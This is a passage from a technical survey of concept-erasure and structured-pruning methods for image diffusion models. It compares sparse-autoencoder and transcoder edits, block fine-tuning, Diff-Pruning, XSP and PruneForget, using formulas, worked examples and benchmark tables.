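Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, applied this to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that comes with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles. The procedure is as follows:

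1. Write 80 prompts for each object, and add the name of a style to produce further prompts. Generate pictures in 50 steps and record the activations of one cross-attention block at every step. Each position in the feature map supplies one training vector.
2. Train one autoencoder for objects and another for styles, on two different blocks in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid. Cywiński and Deja chose these blocks by experiment.
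3. Score every feature at every step for the concept to be erased.
4. Discard features that never activate or that activate unusually often, then select the highest-scoring ones.
5. While generating, pass the block's activations through the autoencoder, change the selected features, convert the result back and send it to the next block.

The score compares a feature's share of the total activation on two sets of data. With $\mu_i(t,D)$ for the average activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ on data $D$, it is

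$$\frac{\mu_i(t,D_c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(t,D_c)}-\frac{\mu_i(t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu_j(t,D_{\neg c})},$$

where $D_c$ contains the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ doesn't. A feature that supplies 4% of the activation for horses and 1% for everything else scores 0.03. Like the TF-IDF score that Wang and colleagues used for classifiers, this one can't be high for a feature that is silent for horses.

Step 5 changes a selected feature's activation $f_i$ only if it is above its average over the whole data set. The new value is $\gamma_c\,\mu_i(t,D_c)\,f_i$, where $\gamma_c$ is negative. For example, if the average on horse pictures, $\mu_i(t,D_c)$, is 2, the current activation is 3 and $\gamma_c=-1$, the new value is $-6$. Setting the feature to zero would be enough to remove its own contribution. A negative value also pushes the activations away from the concept, which may compensate for features the method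 missed. Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as normalised by the average, but the formula multiplies by the average instead of dividing by it. Doubling all the activations therefore quadruples the new value, so a multiplier tuned for one block may be much too strong for another.

They also tested whether the features recognise objects, using a nearest-neighbour classifier with two features per object. It identified the object accurately at most steps. The activations came from the pass with the empty prompt, so the features must have detected the object in the partly formed image rather than from its name. But randomly chosen features also did far better than chance, so the selected features don't hold all the information about an object.

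On UnlearnCanvas, SAeUron scored 95.8% unlearning accuracy for styles (one minus forgetting accuracy, so higher is better). A classifier still recognised 99.1% of the other styles and 99.4% of the objects. SAeUron needed only one feature per style. When it removed 49 of the 50 styles at once, unlearning accuracy was 99.3%, and the classifier recognised the remaining style 96.7% of the time.

Objects were harder for SAeUron to unlearn than styles. Its unlearning accuracy on objects was 78.8%, with 95.5% recognition of other objects and 95.6% of styles. SalUn, the gradient-mask method, scored higher on all three measures, with 86.9%, 96.4% and 99.6%. SAeUron's overall lead, 94.0% to 92.4%, comes entirely from styles.

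### One feature per concept or several

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weaker object results to *feature splitting*, in which an autoencoder spreads one concept over several features. An engineer then has to find both the right number of features and the right multiplier. Testing 30 possible numbers of features with 7 multipliers takes 210 trials per concept, whereas 7 trials would be enough if each concept had only one feature.

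They start from an autoencoder trained in the ordinary way, assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature, and train further with labels. If $v_{i_c}$ is the value of the assigned feature before TopK, the main new loss term is

$$-\log\sigma(v_{i_c}),$$

averaged over the concepts present in the picture, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This rewards the feature for activating strongly when its concept is present. Another term discourages correlations between object features and style features, and a third keeps activations small. For "flowers", the highest feature score rose from 0.017 to 0.040.

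None of these terms directly penalises the cat feature for activating on dogs. The main term applies only when the concept is present, and the correlation penalty doesn't compare one object with another. This may be why similar concepts still interfere with each other, which Cassano and colleagues list as a limitation. Their autoencoder assigns one feature to each of 70 concepts, and they warn that this approach may not work for 20,000 or more.

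In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues object that a single feature may be too restrictive for a detailed concept. Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features and instead trains the autoencoder to give different concepts different activation patterns. It averages the features over the picture, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention links the image to the concept's name, and scales the result to length 1. For two such vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$ from the same concept, it minimises

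$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i^\top u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(u_i^\top u_k/\tau)} .$$

The sum runs over every other sample in the batch. Suppose two horse samples have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the only other sample is a dog with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first horse, and $\tau=0.1$. The loss is 0.31. If training lowers the dog's similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.001. Unlike the loss in SAEmnesia, this one directly pushes dog samples away from horse samples.

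SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder. On a smaller test with objects, an ordinary autoencoder had an unlearning accuracy of 58.1%. The new loss alone raised it to 83.8%, and the extra layer alone lowered it to 47.6%, but together they reached 95.6%. The extra layer seems to help only when the loss trains the encoder to separate concepts.

These are the results for removing single objects on the full benchmark, in per cent:

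| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| SAeUron, as published | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| SAeUron, rerun for the SAEmnesia paper | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

Cassano and colleagues report a 9.2-point improvement over SAeUron, but they compare with their own rerun of its published code. The improvement over SAeUron's original figures is 1.5 points. The rerun erases more and preserves less than the original, so it probably used stronger suppression. SAEParate's lead over SalUn is less than one point.

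The methods differ much more when the target is a combination, such as "dogs in cartoon style", and the model should keep drawing other cartoons and other dogs. The two consistency columns below measure whether style and object survive in prompts that share only one of them with the target:

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
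| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

This comparison favours SAEParate, because Kim and colleagues trained its autoencoder with labels for the combinations themselves and pushed partly matching combinations apart especially strongly. They had to adapt SAEmnesia, which was not designed for combinations. The result shows that an autoencoder can learn to separate overlapping concepts if they are labelled, but not that the generator itself keeps them separate.

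The two sides may also be closer than they appear. Kim and colleagues found that one or two SAEParate features were enough to identify a concept well, and that the features it selected for different objects didn't overlap at all. The number of features per concept may matter less than whether concepts share them.

Removing many objects one after another remains difficult. After nine removals, SAEmnesia still had 92.4% unlearning accuracy, against 64% for SAeUron, but SAEmnesia's average recognition of the remaining objects and styles was only 60.9%. Neither method reliably resists attack. When an attacker with access to the model put five optimised words or word fragments before the prompt, unlearning accuracy on objects fell from 97.6% to 57.5% for SAEmnesia and from 83.7% to 34.2% for SAeUron. Cywiński and Deja had reported only a minimal drop under the same type of attack.

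### Broken pictures

Nine months after proposing SAEmnesia, members of the same group published evidence against this way of using sparse features. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check for visible faults, such as grey blobs or large areas of a single colour. It found them in 57% of SAeUron's edited pictures and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% of the original model's. In a smaller set of SAEmnesia's pictures, a majority of human raters saw faults in 90.7% of them, while the automatic check flagged only 39.5%.

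The negative multipliers appear to be the cause. Activation vectors normally have a length of around 100, but some reached 1,000 after suppression, and later layers were never trained on such values. Setting units to zero can also produce activations unlike those seen in training, but multiplying by a large negative number can make them differ much more.

Faults like these can inflate the forgetting score, because a classifier won't find a cat in a grey blob. Cassano and colleagues tested a gentler edit that used the features only to locate the object. At each step, they overwrote the object's positions and the adjacent ones with activations copied from elsewhere in the same feature map. With SAEmnesia's autoencoder, the share of faulty pictures fell to 15.5%. Recognition of styles rose from 88.5% to 98.0%, while unlearning accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 91.4%. So most of SAEmnesia's forgetting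 probably doesn't depend on damaging the picture.

Including the neighbouring positions in the edit raised unlearning accuracy with SAeUron's autoencoder from 49.1% to 85.4%, so information about the object evidently extends beyond the places where its features are active. Copying helps little when the object fills the picture, and it can't replace a style, which has no location. For dogs, it hardly reduced the faults (from 56.9% to 52.9%). On SDXL-Turbo, it made the pictures much cleaner, but the classifier still recognised the erased object about 86% of the time.

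### What the added network costs

SAeUron, SAEmnesia, SAEParate and the copying method all leave the generator's weights unchanged and remove the class only while the extra network is running. Anyone who has the files can remove that network and recover the original model. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge this and therefore recommend SAeUron only where users have no direct access to the model.

SAeUron also adds 0.2 GB to the model, or about 50 million weights at 32-bit precision, on top of the U-Net's 860 million. Cywiński and Deja measured a 1.9% increase in generation time, while *Concept Acupuncturist* reports a 73.3% increase for the same method on SDXL-Turbo. The implementation probably contributes to this difference, because SDXL-Turbo's lower step count can't explain it alone when the autoencoder also runs fewer times.

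An engineer could build a simpler edit into the weights. If a layer outputs $Wx$ and $v$ is a unit vector, replacing $W$ with $(I-vv^\top)W$ removes the $v$ direction from the output without adding computation when the model runs. No fixed matrix can reproduce a sparse autoencoder's edit, because TopK and the activation threshold make that edit vary with the input.

### Training one block to imitate the edit

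*Concept Acupuncturist* keeps the sparse features but gets rid of the extra network. It uses four publicly available autoencoders, each trained on a different cross-attention block of SDXL-Turbo. The block with the highest-scoring feature for the concept becomes the target. The method suppresses that feature and any other in the block that scores at least a fifth as high, and records what the block would then output. Finally, it fine-tunes the block to produce these outputs without the autoencoder:

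$$\mathbb E_{c}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-y'\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\neg c}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-y\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x$ is the block's recorded input, $y'$ is the altered output for the concept, and $y$ is the original output for other prompts. Training on recorded inputs took about 11 minutes, compared with 21 when running the whole generator.

The paper argues that individual neurons can't locate a concept precisely because they are polysemantic. Its main evidence is a comparison on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Each cell below gives the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer found the concept, followed by the FID. The FID seems to compare the edited model's pictures with the original's, since a method that hardly changed SDXL-Turbo scored 0.6.

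| Method | SDXL-Turbo, one step | SDXL, 30 steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 38.8%, 27.3 | 77.9%, 197.3 | 51.3%, 81.1 |
| SAeUron | 43.7%, 27.9 | 42.1%, 47.4 | 97.4%, 266.8 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 80.0%, 29.8 | 89.2%, 43.4 | 95.4%, 82.3 |

Fine-tuning one block gives the best balance on all three models, but the comparison may be unfair to ConceptPrune. In ConceptPrune's original tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still recognised 7% of parachutes and 6% of churches. In this comparison, the figures for the same model are 74% and 72%. Different prompts, classifiers or settings could explain the gap. No test in the paper isolates the effect of choosing neurons instead of features.

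Another measure in the paper checks whether the same sparse features stay active for unrelated prompts after the edit. The paper's own method scores 0.90 and ConceptPrune scores 0.58. However, the paper acknowledges that this measure may favour methods built on sparse features, as its own is.

ConceptPrune also resisted attacks better. Across three sets of adversarial or suggestive prompts for nudity, 2.8% succeeded against ConceptPrune and 8.6% against Concept Acupuncturist. Setting weights to zero may be less precise than suppressing features, but it seems to remove more of the model's ability to draw the concept.

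Sparse features don't always isolate a concept either. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" left the church in place. Only 45.6% of images generated in one step lost their parachute. After the paper's method erased churches, erasing parachutes in the same block lowered its success rate for churches from 80% to 64%.

### Transcoders in newer generators

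One option in diffusion transformers is to edit how the text reaches the image network. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), Kumar, Joly and colleagues observe that Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity all have a small layer that converts the text encoder's output for the image network. (Infinity is an *autoregressive* model, which predicts a picture piece by piece, from a coarse version to a fine one.) Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a *transcoder*, which works like a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the input.

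Training needs only the text encoder and the layer itself, so no pictures. To erase "Van Gogh", the method finds the 32 features that are active for each piece of the name and pairs them with the 32 that are active for an empty prompt. It then overwrites each selected column of the decoder:

$$W^{(i)}\leftarrow\frac{z_\varnothing^{(\pi(i))}}{z_t^{(i)}+\varepsilon}\,W^{(\pi(i))} .$$

Here $\pi(i)$ is the feature paired with $i$, $z_t$ and $z_\varnothing$ are the activations for the name and for the empty prompt, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. When the name produces activations $z_t$, the factors cancel and the layer outputs what it would for an empty prompt. In a longer prompt, the text encoder may give the name somewhat different activations, so the match is approximate. The rule also overwrites every active feature, including any that other names share.

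Kumar and colleagues tested ten styles and the benchmark's 20 objects, using a vision-language model as the classifier. They report high unlearning accuracy for styles, but the unedited models often fail to draw a recognisable style in the first place. The columns for unedited models below come from subtracting their recognition rates from 100%:

| Model | Styles, unedited | Styles, BLOCK | Objects, unedited | Objects, BLOCK | Objects, UCE | Seconds added per picture |
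|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9 | 69.6 | 5.7 | 68.0 | 84.5 | 0.60 |
| Flux | 68.2 | 88.6 | 4.7 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 0.43 |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2 | 86.8 | 4.4 | 91.2 | 72.5 | 0.17 |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8 | 85.4 | 3.6 | 90.2 | 75.4 | 0.20 |

On Flux, UCE scored 67.4% for styles, no better than the unedited model. The object results are more informative because the unedited models draw objects reliably. BLOCK removes objects well from three of the four models and keeps 84.5% to 96.6% of the other objects recognisable. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fails to remove about a third of the target objects, twice as many as UCE, but preserves the other objects better.

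In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transcoder trained on five of the ten styles reached 71.2% unlearning accuracy on those five and 52.6% on the others. The unedited baseline is around 38%, so the effect on unseen styles is modest, and the training prompts should include whatever the engineer expects to erase.

Kumar and colleagues describe the edit as persistent even when users have the weights, because the generator can't run without the transcoder. But the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux weights are public, so a user could copy the old layer back from them. The image network is also unchanged and can presumably still draw the erased class given a suitable input. In one test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the edit reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from 58.1% to 25.2%.

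Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder makes the model larger. It has 16 times as many features as the layer has inputs, and it adds 2.15 GB of storage to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1.93 GB to Flux. Training took about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5. After that, erasing another concept takes around a second.

### Locating a concept by block

Another approach to diffusion transformers is to locate whole blocks rather than smaller components. In a U-Net, an engineer can roughly guess which stages matter because they work at different resolutions. A transformer's blocks are nearly identical, so the engineer has to measure which ones matter. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) introduces a method for finding the blocks that hold a given piece of knowledge, tests it on several such models and many kinds of knowledge, and then fine-tunes only the blocks it finds. The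 paper reports that this achieves the intended change better than less targeted fine-tuning, disturbs unrelated behaviour less and takes less computation.

A block is too large to be specific to one class. Flux has 12 billion parameters, and each of its blocks has more than a hundred million. Finding the right block narrows down where to train, but training still has to separate the concept from everything else in the block. This fits Li, Liu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning the selected matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked better than zeroing them. Fine-tuning also removes no weights, so the edited generator is as large and as slow as the original.

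## Removing capacity from generators without losing classes

None of the edits described so far makes a diffusion model smaller, and some make it larger. To shrink a generator, an engineer has to find components that no class needs and remove them from the network instead of setting them to zero.

### Why scattered zeros save so little

ConceptPrune zeroes about 0.12% of the weights in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Even if software could skip every multiplication by zero without overhead, a 50-step run would save only about 6% of the work of a single step. On ordinary hardware, scattered zeros save no work.

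In *Efficient Pruning of Text-to-Image Models*, Ramesh and Zhao (2024) zeroed the smallest weights in Stable Diffusion 2 without retraining it. They could remove 47.5% of the text encoder's weights and 35% of the U-Net's, or 38.5% of the whole model's, with little loss of quality. The text encoder failed abruptly at 62.5%, and beyond that point the images were pure noise. The U-Net got worse gradually from about 40%. They describe the result as a large cut in computation, but that would require hardware that can skip scattered zeros. Saving storage is more realistic. With 16-bit weights and one extra bit per weight to mark the zeros, the file would be about a third smaller.

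A real speedup requires removing whole structures and all the parameters tied to them. To remove one channel from a U-Net, the engineer deletes the filter that produces it, its scale and shift in the normalisation layer, and the slice of every later filter that takes it as input. These include filters in the second half of the network if a skip connection carries the channel there. To remove an attention head from a transformer, the engineer deletes its share of the query, key, value and output matrices.

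Removing 30% of the channels in every layer leaves a typical layer with 49% of its weights, because its inputs and outputs both shrink to 70%. But a smaller model is not always faster. *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers* (2025) includes a comparison with a version of FLUX.1-dev cut to 8.9 billion parameters, which took 1,714 milliseconds, while the original took 715.

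### Diff-Pruning

The first structured pruning method designed for diffusion models was Diff-Pruning, by Fang, Ma and Wang (2023), in *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models*. It estimates how much the training loss would change if a group of weights disappeared. With $\ell_t$ for the loss at time step $t$, the importance of group $g$ is

$$I_g=\sum_{w\in g}\Big|\,w\sum_{t:\;\ell_t/\ell_{\max}>\tau}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial w}\Big| .$$

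As in Nguyen and colleagues' score, the product of a weight and its gradient estimates the effect of deleting that weight. Taking absolute values before summing over the group prevents cancellation between weights, so two weights with effects of 0.3 and −0.3 give a score of 0.6 instead of 0. Effects at different time steps can still cancel, because the formula sums the gradients over time before taking absolute values.

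The threshold $\tau$ leaves out steps where the loss is small. The input at these steps is almost all noise, so it is easy to predict. Fang and colleagues argue that the gradients there are mostly uninformative. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.05 keeps 244 of the 1,000 steps and gives an FID of 5.29, compared with 5.49 for all the steps. On a set of celebrity faces, using all the steps worked best.

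On CIFAR-10, Diff-Pruning's best threshold ignores all of the noisiest steps. These are the early steps that fix the layout, and ConceptPrune looks for its concept weights there. Ignoring them could be risky for preserving classes, because a component that matters only while the image's content is taking shape could score low.

After scoring, the method removes the same share of channels from every layer and fine-tunes the model. These are the CIFAR-10 results for models with 19.8 million parameters, cut from 35.7 million:

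| Model | Training steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 800,000 | 4.19 |
| Small model trained from scratch | 100,000 | 9.88 |
| Small model trained from scratch | 800,000 | 5.39 |
| Random channels removed | 100,000 | 5.62 |
| Channels with the smallest weights removed | 100,000 | 5.48 |
| Diff-Pruning | 100,000 | 5.29 |

Inheriting weights from the large model saves training time. Choosing the right channels matters much less, since removing random ones worsens FID by only 0.33 points. Pruned classifiers behaved similarly after long fine-tuning.

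Fang and colleagues also found that generators have less spare capacity than classifiers. Cutting 16% of the computation raised FID from 4.19 to 4.62. A classifier can become less confident and still give the right label, but any change in a generator's output affects the picture.

Their largest test was on a latent diffusion model that generates images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They reduced it from 401 million to 189 million parameters and fine-tuned it for 100,000 steps, a twentieth of the original training. FID rose from 3.60 to 9.16. They report no results for individual classes, so the loss in quality could be spread evenly across classes or concentrated in a few.

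### Pruning channels in GANs

Kim and Yoo (2025), in *Singular Value Scaling*, describe two earlier ways of choosing channels in StyleGAN models. CAGAN, from 2021, is "content-aware": it keeps the connections that matter most for the meaningful part of the picture, such as the face in a portrait. DCP-GAN, from 2024, is "diversity-aware" and keeps the channels that contribute most to differences between pictures. The second idea is closer to preserving classes, but these GANs take no class label. Fang and colleagues cite one paper on class-conditional GANs, *PPCD-GAN* (2022), which combines pruning with class-aware distillation. (In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one.)

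Kim and Yoo tested both methods on a StyleGAN2 for faces, cutting its parameters from 24.7 million to 4.9 million and its computation by 91%. FID rose from 4.02 to 9.23 with CAGAN and 8.17 with DCP-GAN. StyleKD, which starts most of the small generator from random weights and relies on distillation, reached 7.01, so inheriting weights hurt quality at this size.

Kim and Yoo trace the problem to the singular values of the pruned matrices, the largest of which are about 100 times the smallest. A few patterns dominate each layer, and the others are hard to strengthen by fine-tuning. They replace each singular value with its square root before fine-tuning, so values of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. This lowered the FID to 6.60 for DCP-GAN and 6.83 for CAGAN. After this rescaling, the choice between the two scoring rules made little difference.

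### Halving diffusion transformers

By late 2026, engineers could halve some of the largest open image models with very little measured loss. In *Exceeding Structural Pruning for Diffusion Transformers without Training*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced Qwen-Image 1.0 from 20 billion to 10 billion parameters and MiniMax-H3-Image from 33 billion to 16 billion. Their method, XSP, needs no fine-tuning or distillation.

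The easiest savings come from layers that do the same thing for every prompt and so can't be class-specific. A third of Qwen-Image's parameters are in its modulation layers, which turn the time step into scales, shifts and gates for the rest of the network. Each of these layers has a 3,072 × 18,432 matrix, which holds 56.6 million weights. XSP replaces it with two smaller matrices, 3,072 × 48 and 48 × 18,432, which together hold 1.03 million weights, or 98.2% fewer. This works because the input depends only on the time step, so it varies in very few ways.

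XSP then removes attention heads and hidden neurons. It scores a head by the size of its activations times the size of the output weights applied to them. This score is much like ConceptPrune's, but XSP removes the lowest-scoring heads. After each cut, it refits the remaining output weights by least squares to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. Suppose the deleted feature $r$ is usually about 0.8 times a surviving feature $s$. The refit adds 0.8 times $r$'s old weight to $s$'s weight, which restores most of the lost contribution.

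This refit matters far more than the scoring. In one test, Zhang and colleagues cut every feed-forward layer from 12,288 to 7,168 neurons and measured the score on GenEval, a test of whether the requested objects appear. The unpruned model scores 0.870:

| How neurons were ranked | Without refitting | With refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 0.000 | 0.823 |
| Size of weights and activations | 0.234 | 0.808 |

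The ranking that worked better before refitting worked slightly worse afterwards. A component's importance therefore depends on whether the network is refitted after the component is deleted, because the rest of the network can compensate for the loss of some components but not others.

Finally, XSP gives each layer its own width. It measures each layer's remaining error at several widths, then uses dynamic programming to find the combination with the lowest total error for the available number of parameters. In the final 10-billion-parameter model, this raised the GenEval score from 0.819 to 0.847.

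The 10-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.52% across five benchmarks. PPCL, which trains its pruned model to imitate the original, lost 6.88% at the same size, or 3.29% after further fine-tuning. Amber-Image, another compressed version, which had both kinds of training, scored higher than XSP on two benchmarks. The 16-billion-parameter MiniMax model lost 0.03%. PPCL nearly doubled Qwen-Image's speed with half the parameters and reduced GPU memory use by about a third.

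These methods use the same smaller network at every time step. *MosaicDiff* (2025) instead prunes a separate subnetwork for each of three stages of denoising, and *Diff-ES* (2026) also prunes by stage. Pruning by stage suits components that matter only at some steps. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists this kind of sparsity as an open challenge.

Reducing the number of steps often saves more than pruning, and the two savings multiply. Ying and Li (2026), in *Bridging Diffusion Pruning and Step Distillation with Teacher-Aligned Repair*, pruned a small diffusion model by 20% and trained it to generate in one step, reaching an FID of 3.12. With 30% pruned, the FID was 4.26. Training the pruned model directly for one-step generation gave unusable pictures, so the model first needed a short repair stage in which it learned to match the original on noisy images.

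### Keeping components that only a few classes need

Diff-Pruning and XSP score components by their average effect on a sample of pictures. A class that makes up 1% of the sample has about 1% of the influence on the average. The table applies three rules to the invented components A to D from the start, assuming that 1% of the pictures show airplanes, 49% horses and 50% trucks:

| Component | Lowest score over classes | Average over pictures | Highest score over classes |
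|---|---|---|---|
| A (airplanes only) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| B (all classes) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C (no class) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D (airplanes and trucks) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The average score hardly distinguishes A from C, which is useless. DisCEdit-SP's rule, which uses the lowest score, has the same weakness. To protect every class, an engineer would have to rank components by their highest score and delete those that matter to no class.

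For a generator, the pruning rule should also replace total variation distance with each component's effect on the output, measured separately for each class. Total variation distance can be high for a unit that only carries the class label. With Diff-Pruning's gradients, scoring 1,000 classes separately would take about 1,000 times as much computation as computing one average score.

The highest score is also sensitive to noise. If a component has no effect on any of 1,000 classes and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the largest estimate will typically be more than three standard errors above zero. Many useless components would look essential to some class, so the engineer would need many pictures per class or would have to keep too many components. For text-to-image models, someone also has to list the concepts to protect. Adaptive Prompt-Tailored Pruning (APTP)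 sends each prompt to one of several pruned networks instead of using a single network for all prompts, but it groups prompts by complexity rather than by class.

It is harder to establish whether rare classes suffer first. The closest measurements come from Kim and Yoo, who pruned a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with Diff-Pruning. They measured fidelity with precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones. They measured variety with recall, the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones, and with coverage, a version of recall that is less sensitive to outliers.

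| Channels removed | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.19 | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.897 |
| 30% | 5.49 | 0.671 | 0.742 | 0.888 |
| 50% | 7.77 | 0.670 | 0.720 | 0.861 |
| 70% | 9.87 | 0.665 | 0.702 | 0.836 |

The pruned models generate images that are about as realistic as before but less varied, as expected if unusual images disappear first. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so the loss may be within classes, such as fewer unusual poses of cats. On celebrity faces, recall also fell but coverage didn't. The loss of a single ImageNet class would be too small to detect with either measure, since it could lower recall by at most about 0.001.

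Shirkavand and colleagues got mixed results when they fine-tuned a pruned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The model produced less nudity than the original, although they had done nothing to suppress it. But it imitated Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh as well as before, even though COCO contains few if any of their paintings.

XSP has a similar weak point. Its refit uses 512 captioned pictures, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of pictures. If $r$ is about 0.8 times $s$ in all 512 pictures, but some rare animal activates $r$ and not $s$, the refit can't restore $r$'s contribution for that animal, and benchmarks of common objects would not show the loss.

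### PruneForget

If pruning is going to cost the model something, an engineer who also has to erase a class can try to make that class bear the cost. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, use the forget set to decide which channels to prune. For a group $g$ of weights that have to be removed together, they compute

$$S_g=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{w\in g}\big(\partial \ell_{\text{uni}}(\text{forget})/\partial w\big)^2}{\sum_{w\in g}\big(\partial \ell(\text{retain})/\partial w\big)^2+\delta}} .$$

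This is close to the gradient ratio in the fifth definition of a class-specific component, but for whole groups. They rescale it to $S'_g=1+S_g/\text{median}(S)$, so that a typical group gets 2, and use it in two of the method's three stages:

1. *Sparse training.* Before pruning, they train the network with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and multiply each group's penalty by $S'_g$. The training also raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
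2. *Pruning.* They divide each group's ordinary importance by $S'_g$ and remove the lowest-ranked groups. A group with importance 4 and $S'=2$ gets 2.0, so it goes before a group with importance 3 and $S'=1.2$, which gets 2.5.
3. *Fine-tuning.* They train the smaller network on the retain set, with occasional steps that raise the loss on the forget set.

The loss $\ell_{\text{uni}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from being uninformative. For a classifier, it is the divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution over the labels. A diffusion model doesn't predict label probabilities, so Tai and colleagues use the squared error between the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ and fresh random noise $\xi$ unrelated to the picture.

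The two versions aren't equivalent. Because $\xi$ is independent of the prediction and has mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb E_\xi\lVert\hat\epsilon-\xi\rVert^2=\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2+d .$$

On average, the gradient therefore shows which weights affect the size of the predicted noise. That size is about the same whatever the picture shows, so a group could score high on airplanes because it affects the noise prediction for every class. The denominator only partly corrects for this because it uses a different loss.

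In classifiers, the score helps. Tai and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget a random half of CIFAR-10 and measured the average gap in accuracy between it and a network retrained without those images and then pruned. The gap was 0.06 points with their score, 0.73 when every group had the same score, and 1.09 with random scores. Using only the forget-set gradient gave 0.07, so dividing by the retain-set gradient added almost nothing. That may be because a random half of the data, unlike a class, has no features of its own.

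### PruneForget on diffusion models

For diffusion models, Tai and colleagues combine their score with Diff-Pruning, which has no sparse training, so only the last two stages apply. They remove 30% of the channels in each layer. In the CIFAR-10 model, this reduces the parameters from 36.1 million to 14.1 million and the number of multiplications by a factor of 2.9. (Kim and Yoo's 30% left 19.8 million, so pruning ratios from different papers may not be comparable.)

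They erased five classes, one at a time. Each cell gives the share of pictures in which a classifier still recognised the erased class, followed by the FID on the other classes:

| Erased class | Retrained, then pruned | Pruned, no unlearning | PruneForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1.1%, 17.1 | 1.8%, 17.2 | 1.3%, 17.5 |
| Cat | 4.5%, 16.0 | 5.1%, 16.6 | 4.6%, 15.8 |
| Dog | 1.2%, 16.3 | 1.6%, 16.3 | 1.3%, 16.4 |
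| Horse | 0.9%, 17.5 | 1.0%, 17.3 | 0.9%, 17.5 |
| Truck | 0.3%, 16.8 | 0.9%, 17.3 | 0.6%, 17.4 |

On average, PruneForget is within 0.13 points of the retrained model's recognition rate and 0.26 of its FID, and takes about 7 hours instead of 4.6 days. But this hardly tests unlearning, because a model that was pruned and fine-tuned without any unlearning step forgot the class almost as well (middle column). The fine-tuning used only the nine other classes, and 100,000 steps of it were probably enough to erase the tenth.

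The ImageNet experiment is more informative. It uses DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that pruning reduces from 675 million to 309 million parameters, with 2.3 times fewer multiplications. Here the class survives ordinary pruning. SFRon, the unlearning method in the table, is the one that Huang and colleagues derived from second derivatives:

| Erased class | Pruned, no unlearning | SFRon, then pruned | Pruned, then SFRon | PruneForget |
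|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur-crested cockatoo | 95.8%, 12.5 | 94.6%, 12.4 | 0%, 115.0 | 0%, 13.0 |
| Golden retriever | 98.0%, 12.7 | 97.2%, 12.7 | 0%, 115.7 | 0%, 13.7 |
| White wolf | 97.4%, 12.7 | 91.2%, 13.2 | 0%, 21.6 | 0%, 13.4 |
| Arctic fox | 90.2%, 12.6 | 95.0%, 12.9 | 0%, 316.2 | 0%, 13.5 |
| Otter | 96.8%, 12.8 | 89.2%, 12.8 | 0%, 22.3 | 0%, 13.8 |

Only PruneForget erases every target class while keeping the FID close to that of ordinary pruning. Retraining DiT-XL/2 would have taken too much computation, so the distance from a retrained model is unknown. It may be considerable, because PruneForget's model generates pure noise when given an erased class. The FID is based on 10,000 images, about ten for each remaining class, so it would not show whether erasing the white wolf also made images of other wolves worse.

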